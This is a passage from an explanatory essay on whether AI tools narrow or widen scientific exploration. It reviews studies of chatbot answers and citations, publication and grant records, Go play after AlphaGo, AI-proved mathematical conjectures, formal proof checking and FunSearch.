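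Huang and colleagues add that confident language persisted, but their figures show that words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling by 30% and 50% in the same two comparisons. The answers shifted more toward a flat tone than toward greater confidence. The loss of hedges can still matter for a weak hypothesis, since a "perhaps" may be the reader's only sign that a rival explanation exists. Few readers will find that explanation elsewhere. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

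### Reading lists of famous papers

Scientists who ask a chatbot for literature tend to get papers that are already widely cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that several models supplied and kept those that exist. The median paper among these had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the four fields studied had between 50 and 100. At least 90% of the papers from the two GPT-5 models tested were free to read, compared with roughly half of all published research.

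The gap in citations looks very large, but human reference lists would show one too. Suppose a field has 99 papers with 60 citations each and one paper with 5,940. The median paper has 60 citations, but half of all citations go to the most cited one. A fair test has to compare the papers models cite with the papers human authors cite, not with the typical paper.

Algaba and colleagues found that models amplify the human preference for highly cited papers and prestigious journals, as summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025). The models also favoured more recent papers. In an earlier test, described in *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), Petiska had ChatGPT write literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science. ChatGPT also favoured highly cited papers, but it favoured older ones. The preference for highly cited papers is therefore better established than any preference for newer or older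 ones.

A chatbot with this bias will tend to overlook highly novel articles in the years before they are widely cited. A tool that searches a full database of papers could avoid the problem if it does not rank results by citations.

### When people can see what is popular

A citation count shows what other people chose, which can change what the next person chooses. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured this effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

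Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, starting at zero.

Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. They also made success harder to predict, because different songs became the most popular in different worlds. Both effects grew when the website listed songs by number of downloads instead of at random. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Chance strongly affected how the other songs did. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another.

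If everyone uses the same ranking, nobody can see that a different song might have become the most popular. Dividing listeners into eight worlds, each with its own ranking, gave more songs a chance, for the same reason that separating players into pairs kept two lines of discovery going in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

In a later experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the ranking, presenting the least downloaded songs as the most popular. Many songs did better or worse in line with their false ranks, but the very best ones gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

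The recovery depended on people being able to judge a song for themselves within a few minutes. Readers cannot judge a neglected hypothesis that quickly, and testing it may take years, so a low rank can last much longer. Hypotheses, unlike songs, can also be false, and a ranking that places bad ones low helps readers.

### Recommending things nobody has tried

A recommendation system faces a bandit problem because it can learn whether people like a new video only by showing it to some of them, and most new videos are worse than the established favourites. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), Yi Su and colleagues at Google tested whether such exploration is worthwhile on a short-video platform with billions of users.

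Engineers usually test a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with the others. Exploration tends to look useless or harmful in such tests because the comparison group also benefits from what it discovers. Suppose that seeing untested videos makes the exploring users 1% less satisfied, but the good videos discovered this way later make everyone 3% more satisfied. The exploring group ends up 2% better off and the comparison group 3%, so the test shows a loss of one percentage point even though both groups have gained.

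Su and colleagues solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group benefited only from its own discoveries. With this design, exploration increased the number of new videos that found an audience. In separate tests, the researchers made fewer videos available to some users and linked the smaller collection to a worse experience in the long run.

The result supports exploration, but in a setting where exploring is easy, because a dull video takes only a few seconds of a viewer's time and feedback is immediate. The system also learns what people enjoy, which may include false claims.

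The test's design may be more useful to science than its result. A funder who compares laboratories that explore with laboratories that don't will make the same mistake as the engineers, because the laboratories that don't explore can also read the explorers' published discoveries.

### Facebook's ban on a claim about COVID-19

A platform can also remove a claim outright. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added several claims to the list of COVID-19 misinformation it would remove, including the claim that the disease was man-made or manufactured. On 26 May 2021, it announced that it would no longer remove this claim, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

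One laboratory hypothesis is that scientists engineered the virus, and the other is that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory that was studying it. The wording of Facebook's rule matters because it named only the first. Many posts treated the two as one, and moderators working quickly could easily have done the same.

Facebook had respectable evidence for its rule. In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and colleagues analysed the virus's genome in *Nature Medicine* and concluded that it was not a laboratory construct. That April, American intelligence agencies said they agreed with the scientific consensus that the virus was neither man-made nor genetically modified. In February 2021, the international team that the WHO sent to Wuhan called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. Facebook also faced many false claims about the pandemic, and a simple rule is easier to enforce than case-by-case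 judgement. Some of the claims came from people who, like paid propagandists, would not have changed their minds whatever the evidence.

The case against the rule was already strong at the time. Nobody had found the animal that passed the virus to humans. The genome analysis suggested that engineering was unlikely, but it could not show where the outbreak began. In their April 2020 statement, the intelligence agencies said they were still examining whether a laboratory accident was responsible. In March 2021, the head of the WHO said that all hypotheses remained open and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In May, 18 scientists argued in a letter to *Science* that natural and laboratory origins were both still viable and needed a proper investigation.

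The claim that the virus came from a laboratory was also less dangerous than most of the others that Facebook removed. Someone can believe it and still get vaccinated, whereas a person who thinks a vaccine is poisonous may refuse it and die. The belief did other harm, such as feeding hostility towards Asian people, but Facebook could have acted against the hostility directly.

On the evidence of February 2021, Facebook could fairly have labelled the claim that the virus was engineered as unlikely. Removing it would have been justified only if no important evidence was still to come, and official investigators were still looking for some. In internal emails from July 2021, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023, the Facebook executive Nick Clegg asked why the company had removed the claim instead of demoting or labelling it. A colleague replied that they had been under pressure from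 the administration and others, and should not have done it.

The reversal did not show that the claim was true. In August 2021, most American intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had probably not been genetically engineered, and the agencies disagreed about whether it had come from a laboratory or an animal. Banning a hypothesis before the investigation has finished can be a mistake even if the hypothesis is false.

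It is harder to say how much the ban held back discovery. Virologists could analyse genomes and publish papers without Facebook. The ban could have reduced public demand for an investigation or made scientists more reluctant to raise the subject, but it lasted less than four months and coincided with many other events.

### What the published rules for chatbots say

Chatbot developers have mostly chosen to regulate how their systems discuss contested claims, and several publish their rules.

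- OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in the versions published in 2025, tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. They should describe significant perspectives, particularly those that reliable evidence supports, and give a straight answer where the facts are clear, as with the shape of the Earth.
- Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and warns against false balance. Claude should be able to make the best case for a view it does not hold, in terms that the view's supporters would accept. Its confidence should follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies.
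- Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for a wide range of viewpoints on questions that facts or authoritative sources cannot settle, unless the user asks for a particular one.

None of these rules resembles Facebook's ban. Under each of them, a user who asks about an unpopular scientific hypothesis should get an explanation of it and an assessment of the evidence. Anthropic's rule comes closest to assigning claims calibrated probabilities, since it lets the model disagree with an official body. The other two give more weight to reliable or authoritative sources, which is closer to filtering claims by where they come from.

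The rules help less when a user doesn't know that a rival hypothesis exists. Someone who asked in 1975 what causes ulcers would have had no reason to ask about bacteria. The bacterial theory might not have counted as a significant perspective, so a model could have followed all three sets of rules and discussed only acid.

Developers could fill this gap without giving every eccentric theory equal attention. When a user asks about an unsettled scientific question, the model could name the most promising neglected alternative to the leading theory, estimate its chance of being right and describe a test that would help settle the question. This would be a distraction in answers to most everyday questions, so it would make more sense in tools for researchers. Developers would also have to check that their models do this, because a model's answers may not follow the company's published rules.

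## Publication and grant records since scientists adopted AI

If AI is changing which hypotheses scientists test, the change should eventually appear in their papers and grant proposals. Researchers have searched millions of these documents for signs that scientists are exploring a narrower range of ideas. They mostly measure the variety of topics, because nobody has a reliable way to count hypotheses on that scale.

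### How much ground AI papers cover

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

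The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers to test the model. Measured against their labels, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and the score falls for both missed AI papers and papers wrongly identified as AI. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

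This study counts research as using AI only if the paper's title or abstract shows that it used an AI method. These methods include neural networks and older statistical techniques, such as principal component analysis. A biologist who gets a hypothesis from a chatbot and doesn't mention it is counted as not using AI.

Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of topics as follows:

1. A language model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.
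2. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same discipline. The samples had to be equal because a larger one would usually reach further.
3. They found the centre of each sample and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They call this distance the *knowledge extent*.
4. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of non-AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers are spread. This second measure is a useful check because a single unusual paper can determine the knowledge extent of a whole sample.

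### What the 4.63% compares

The paper's abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This claim goes further than the measurement, which compares AI papers with other papers and does not show that science covers a narrower range of topics than it used to, or than it would without AI.

Only seven or eight papers in every 1,000 used AI. Even if each of them had replaced a more unusual paper, the range of science as a whole would hardly have changed. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science covers at least as wide a range as before. These figures don't support the claim by Lisa Messeri, who had earlier warned of scientific monocultures, that AI is "a tool that benefits individuals but destroys science" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*). *Claims about AI and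 science* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, adds that a narrower focus need not be bad.

The comparison may also be unfair to AI papers. A critic on the blog Programmable Mutter points out that the researchers selected these papers by their shared technical vocabulary, such as "neural network", and then used a model to measure closeness from the same text. Papers that share any popular method might look narrow by this measure. Hao and colleagues could test this with the nanotechnology papers they had already identified to compare citation patterns. If those papers also covered about 5% less ground than others, the result would have little to do with AI.

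The study is even weaker evidence about chatbots. About 88% of the papers appeared before 2023. Hao and colleagues analysed the 4.8 million later papers separately and found results in the same direction. But even in 2025, the most common AI method in these papers was a type of neural network used mainly for images, followed by the support vector machine, a much older method for sorting data into classes. Large language models came third. The narrowing therefore mostly involves AI used to analyse data, which affects exploration differently from AI that proposes hypotheses.

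### Research where the data are

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because scientists who use AI need data and so move to topics where data are plentiful. Zhao reports that the researchers suspect a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the results attract more scientists to the same problems.

To test the idea, they counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset" in their titles and abstracts. Topics where these words appeared more often also had a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 from 2023 on. A topic's earlier citations and its funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use.

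Data availability probably explains part of the pattern, but this test is crude. Scientists who use AI are likely to write about their datasets, so AI use may raise the word count as well as follow from abundant data. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics. And when the researchers divided topics into ten tiers by data abundance, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers in every tier. Something besides differences in data abundance between topics must contribute, possibly shared vocabulary.

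If the explanation is even partly right, it matters a great deal for unpopular hypotheses, because people rarely collect data on an idea nobody takes seriously. An AI system trained on ulcer patients' records in 1975 would have had plenty of information about acid and surgery, but very little about bacteria. It could have improved treatments based on the acid theory without giving doctors a reason to look for *Helicobacter pylori*.

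Zhao quotes the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, who would respond by building better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. This seems more promising than discouraging AI where it works. But someone would have to fund data on neglected questions before knowing whether those questions were worth asking, and the trial of 20 patients faces the same problem.

### What scientists gain from using AI

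Scientists have good reason to choose topics with enough data for AI to use. In Hao and colleagues' study, AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

Much of this gap must come from differences between scientists who use AI and those who don't. A scientist who writes more papers has more chances to write at least one with AI. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it, 7% of scientists with ten papers would count as AI users, compared with 20% of those with 30 papers. The researchers also compared people who started using AI in the third year of their careers with people who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published about 10% more papers and received 24% more citations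 annually. These advantages are useful but far smaller than the headline figures.

*Evidence that artificial intelligence is increasing the impact, but narrowing the scope* (2026), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, also notes that selection could explain some of the differences. It still describes the situation as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each scientist gains from using AI while science loses breadth. Kitcher's chemists faced much the same problem when they all chose X-rays. The post recommends rewarding novelty and breadth, since an agreement among scientists not to use AI would be almost impossible to enforce.

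Hao and colleagues also found 22% less *follow-on engagement* with AI papers, meaning that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other less often. If ten papers cite one original, 45 links among them are possible, so nine actual links give a score of 20%. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people build on one famous paper without building on each other's work.

Some of the difference may simply reflect the popularity of AI papers, which attract more citations. If the original attracts 20 papers with 18 links among them, the average paper has as many links as before, but the score falls to about 9% because 190 links are now possible. The papers that cite an AI paper also cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite other papers. A chemist and a cardiologist who use the same image-analysis method have little reason to cite each other, so the lack of links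 between their papers may be a sign that the method has spread widely.

### Grant proposals that resemble recent awards

Scientists choose many of their hypotheses when they apply for funding, before they write a paper. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this stage at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large universities and added about 131,000 public awards. All the proposals and awards had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

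The researchers estimated AI use from the abstracts. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before chatbots were common, and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in any later abstract. The share rose sharply from 2023, and grants split into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another with around 10% to 15%.

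Qian and colleagues measured a grant's *distinctiveness* as its average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked each grant against others from the same agency and year. Grants with high AI use (the 75th percentile) tended to rank lower in distinctiveness than those with low use (the 25th percentile), by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH.

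These comparisons test whether the same investigator's proposals are more conventional when they contain more AI text, so a general tendency for cautious people to use AI cannot explain the result. Unlike Hao and colleagues' figures, they also concern language models specifically.

To test whether AI only makes different ideas sound alike, Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive the 2021 abstracts were before and after the language model rewrote them. Average distinctiveness hardly changed, which suggests that the later proposals differed in content as well as wording. The test covers only the rewriting of finished abstracts, so it cannot show whether AI suggested safer projects to the people who used it.

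The same professor might write an ambitious proposal by hand and use a chatbot to prepare a routine follow-up study before a deadline. AI use would then be correlated with conventional ideas without causing them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as correlations. To measure AI's effect, a university could offer AI help to a random half of its applicants and compare the two groups' proposals.

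The ranking compares grants from the same year, so the average rank stays at about 50 even if every proposal becomes more conventional. The study therefore shows which grants were more similar to earlier awards, but not whether the agencies' whole portfolios narrowed.

Among NIH proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded. Reviewers may have preferred clearer writing, or projects that looked familiar. The researchers found no such relationship at the NSF, but they had only 1,600 NSF proposals and could have missed a small one. NIH awards with high AI use produced about 5% more publications, but no detectable increase in highly cited papers. These counts cover only the first year or two after the award, when even the best novel work may have few citations.

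If the NIH favours these proposals, applicants have a reason to write more of them, whatever first caused the pattern. Reviewers could reduce this incentive by scoring the importance of the question separately from how well the proposal is written.

### After a breakthrough

Computer science gives a clearer picture of change over time, though AI is often the subject of research there as well as a tool. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues examined 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers were divided among keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate.

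The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The coefficient then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. More than half of all researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. Lu and colleagues describe the researchers most likely to move as mid-career, but by their measure the likelihood peaked about 32 years after a researcher's first paper. The other subfields were therefore losing some of their most experienced people.

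This is better evidence of a field narrowing than Hao and colleagues' comparison of two groups. But the narrowing began five years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started it. The main cause seems to be that AI became exciting to study.

Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas entered and left use. They counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as out of use after three years below that standard. New ideas appeared at a higher rate after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, but the rate later fell each time. The number of ideas in use grew towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and then dropped below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer.

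Breakthroughs first increased variety, then reduced it. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that bigger breakthroughs wear out faster, but the evidence for this comes from only two cycles. A third cycle began with large language models and is too recent to judge, as the researchers accept.

New nouns are also a poor measure of new hypotheses. This method would count a new product name that appeared in enough papers, but it would have missed the important hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, because that contains no new noun.

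Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. AlphaFold produced a smaller rise in new ideas than an earlier advance in electron microscopy had, but the number of ideas in active use grew strongly. They think this is because AlphaFold solved protein structures that other methods had failed to solve, so biologists could return to questions they had nearly abandoned. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, AI helped neglected ideas by making them easier to test rather than by proposing them.

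The paper also warns against a rule that several conferences use to relieve overloaded peer review, which requires people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five submit about 20 papers each per round and the others about two. The five make up 5% of the reviewer pool if everyone is equally available to review. Under a moderate version of the rule, their weight rises to about 31%, before reviewers are matched to papers by subject, and accepted papers move towards their tastes. The simulated reviewers give taste much more weight than quality, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect at real conferences. But a conference could avoid the risk by letting prolific authors do other work, such as checking code, instead of extra reviews.

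### Scientists entering new fields

In biomedicine, by contrast, a growing share of scientists have published in fields new to them. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical research. In 2025, 35.5% published in at least one field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. If the trend before 2023 had continued, the figure would have been about 29%.

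Individual scientists can broaden their work without broadening the range of subjects that science covers. If one researcher works on proteins and another on imaging, and then both work on both, each has doubled their range but together they still cover the same two subjects. Zheng and colleagues therefore also looked at papers collectively. After 2022, papers in the major fields were less concentrated in a few topics, and people leaving the same home field spread out more evenly across other fields. The trend in computer science is the opposite. The difference may arise because biomedical researchers are adopting a wider range of methods while computer scientists concentrate on AI.

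The increase in exploration was largest among established scientists and scientists from low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language, which may be because AI makes unfamiliar literature easier to read. Work by Azoulay and colleagues suggests that this exploration could matter, because newcomers to a subfield wrote many of its most cited papers after an eminent scientist in it died.

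It is less certain that AI caused the increase. Authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing were already more exploratory before 2023 than similar authors with little AI text, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to adopt AI and that AI may have made them more adventurous. Other changes after the pandemic, such as more remote collaboration and different funding priorities, could also have contributed to the increase.

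Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, found a more mixed pattern in about two million papers from 2021 to 2024. They measured *disruption*, which is high when later papers cite a work but not the sources it built on. If seven of ten later papers cite only the work and three also cite its sources, the score is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. When they compared papers by the same author in the same field, AI-assisted writing was associated with less disruption in 2021 and more from 2023 on.

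In Hao and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI papers were less disruptive than others. Hao and colleagues looked for AI as a research method, whereas Yan and Ni looked for signs of AI in the prose, so a paper could count as AI in one study and not in the other.

A higher disruption score is not necessarily a good sign, because a paper can score well simply by citing obscure sources that nobody else cites. Yan and Ni also found that papers with more AI text still drew on a wider range of fields than others, but this relationship was much weaker in 2024 than in 2022. They suggest that AI may help scientists more with recombining work close to their own subject than with bringing in ideas from distant ones.

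### Lost topics and lost hypotheses

None of these studies tested whether the missing variety contained any true hypotheses. Topic measures could miss such a loss. In 1975, they would have placed a proposal to treat ulcers by reducing stomach acid close to a proposal to look for bacteria in ulcers, because both were about ulcers. Gastroenterologists could have abandoned the bacterial theory without their topics becoming narrower. Counts of null statements in abstracts come closer to measuring hypotheses, but they mix predictions with results.

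Topics can also narrow without the loss of anything valuable. A proposal may differ from recent awards because it is original or because it makes no sense, and both raise an agency's distinctiveness score. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, AI advice greatly reduced diversity on some problems where it improved the results.

Hao and colleagues checked whether broader subfields do better science. Across 252 subfields, breadth had almost no relationship with average citations or disruption. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, and argue that it probably gives science more opportunities. But they also found no benefit from variety, and the evidence for either interpretation is limited because citations don't measure the value of a hypothesis that nobody tested.

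A funding agency could learn more from an experiment with proposals that reviewers considered sound but did not fund. It could fund random samples of the most and least distinctive ones, and later count how many hypotheses in each group held up. It would need more than 400 grants in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 5% and 10%.

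## Discoveries made with AI in games, mathematics and research

In games and mathematics, AI systems have found good ideas that experts had overlooked or thought wrong. These fields give clearer evidence than publication records do, because a game ends in a win or a loss and a proof either works or doesn't. Publication records cannot show whether AI has led anyone to a true idea that people would otherwise have missed.

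### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to many experts. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Because the program separately estimated which moves would lead to a win, it could choose a move it would almost never have played if it had only imitated people.

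AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Human games were therefore unnecessary for playing well, and may even have held the earlier version back.

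In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after alternative moves. Players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that had never appeared in the records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

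The timing suggests AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. These findings are better evidence about skill than about exploration, since players could have improved by memorising the program's moves.

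Other records suggest the new variety was limited. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* examined 118,348 games and found that the first two moves became moderately more varied after AlphaGo. Year-to-year change jumped in 2018 but later fell to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players seem to have tried new continuations within familiar openings.

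Since 2017, human moves have also matched the programs' choices much more often. The first professional to copy a program's strange move breaks with tradition, but a few years later a player who makes the same move may just be following everyone else. AI can therefore lead a community to replace its old habits with new ones. Similarly, people in nine of Brinkmann and colleagues' 15 mixed populations kept the machines' strategy to the end.

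### Famous problems in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis appeared in December, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

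AI systems are proving conjectures that people believed but could not prove, as well as finding counterexamples to others. Many conjectures claim that something is true in every case, so a single counterexample refutes them, and a machine can search for one by trying many cases. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

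Solving a famous problem does not in itself show that AI explores unpopular ideas, because many people already work on such problems. However, even when thousands of people work on a question, hardly any of them may try a particular answer or method.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours one step away, which makes about 2*n* pairs. Some longer distances give more pairs. At five steps a point has 12 neighbours, because 3² + 4² = 5², so there are about 6*n* pairs, and shrinking the grid turns five steps into one unit. At √1105 steps a point has 32 neighbours, which makes about 16*n* pairs.

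Longer distances need larger grids, so this gain grows very slowly. Erdős showed that a grid gives at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same is true for the best possible arrangement.

The hypothesis that Erdős was wrong was weak, because nobody had substantially improved on the grid in nearly 80 years and the conjecture held for most other ways of measuring distance. It was also unpopular, because most experts agreed with Erdős. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom thinks most of their effort went into proving the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

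OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The company had not built the model specifically for mathematics and had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This refutes the conjecture even if δ is tiny, because δ does not shrink as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

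The new construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer number systems of this kind. The natural next step, which is to pick one of them and use more and more prime numbers to create extra pairs as Erdős did, looks unpromising. Sawin's explanation, which Alon and colleagues include, is that this gives exactly Erdős's old result, whichever system one picks.

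The model also reversed the second part of the method, keeping the set of primes fixed and using a sequence of ever larger number systems. The combination works, although changing only the number system brings no improvement. Similarly, in the example of the patient interviews and the hospital database, a team had to change two linked choices at once to reach the best result. Jacob Tsimerman had once considered letting the number systems grow while looking for a counterexample, but he found the idea intimidating and made no progress.

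The rest of the proof relied on theorems that number theorists already knew. According to Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked out the successful one methodically.

According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number systems, and a good knowledge of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time it took them to study the AI's solution, but nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

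*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a group of AI agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that later worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access. The system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used this record to choose its next direction. It reached the central idea of OpenAI's proof in its draft. However, the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that a counterexample existed.

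The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two other conjectures that were found to be false in July 2026, one 30 years old and the other 153. AI systems have also applied methods across distant subjects. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

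### What a dependable check makes possible

A system that tries improbable ideas will mostly produce wrong ones. Its reliability, meaning how often the answers it reports are correct, depends on how well the wrong ideas are filtered out before anyone sees the results.

If a check passes every right idea and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and a proportion *p* of all the ideas checked are right, then the share of ideas that pass that are right is p/(p + (1 − p)f).

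| Share of wrong ideas that pass | Reported ideas that are right, if 1 idea in 100 is | Reported ideas that are right, if 1 idea in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If the check on a system's ideas is imperfect, the system becomes less reliable as its ideas become less probable, so a developer who wants reliable answers has to keep it close to conventional ideas. A better check allows more exploration. With a perfect one, the system can try ideas that have a one-in-a-million chance of being right and still report only correct results.

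In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, Tsoukalas, Ruiz and colleagues had AI systems write proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically, because the models' ordinary arguments were too unreliable. Their best system resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Colleagues would soon stop listening to an expert who was wrong 97% of the time, but Lean can reject failed proofs without wasting anyone's time.

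OpenAI used the same approach on a larger scale in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, most of them full solutions. They estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result, which is low for problems of this importance.

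Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, so the release as a whole was less reliable than if every proof had been checked perfectly. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so if someone mistranslates the original question, a flawless proof can answer a different one.

Being able to check answers does not provide the ideas needed to find them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems $300 per problem. The proof assistant Lean checked every answer, but GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems (3%).

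### Keeping varied candidates

A reliable score can also narrow a search if the system always builds on its best result so far. The simulated people in Lazer and Friedman's study had an exact score for each approach and still settled on one too early. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues designed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, to avoid this problem, as they describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

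FunSearch looks for a computer program that constructs a good solution to a problem.

1. It keeps several separate collections of programs, called islands.
2. It takes a few good programs from one island and asks a language model to write a new one based on them.
3. It runs the new program and scores the result. Programs that fail are discarded, and the others join the same island.
4. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

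Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by their pattern of scores on different tests, then chooses a group before choosing a program from it. Otherwise, many near-copies of one program could crowd out a different one. The islands work like the pairs in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, which developed separately and then learned from each other. Restarting the worst islands limits how long an unsuccessful approach can survive, so the diversity is transient.

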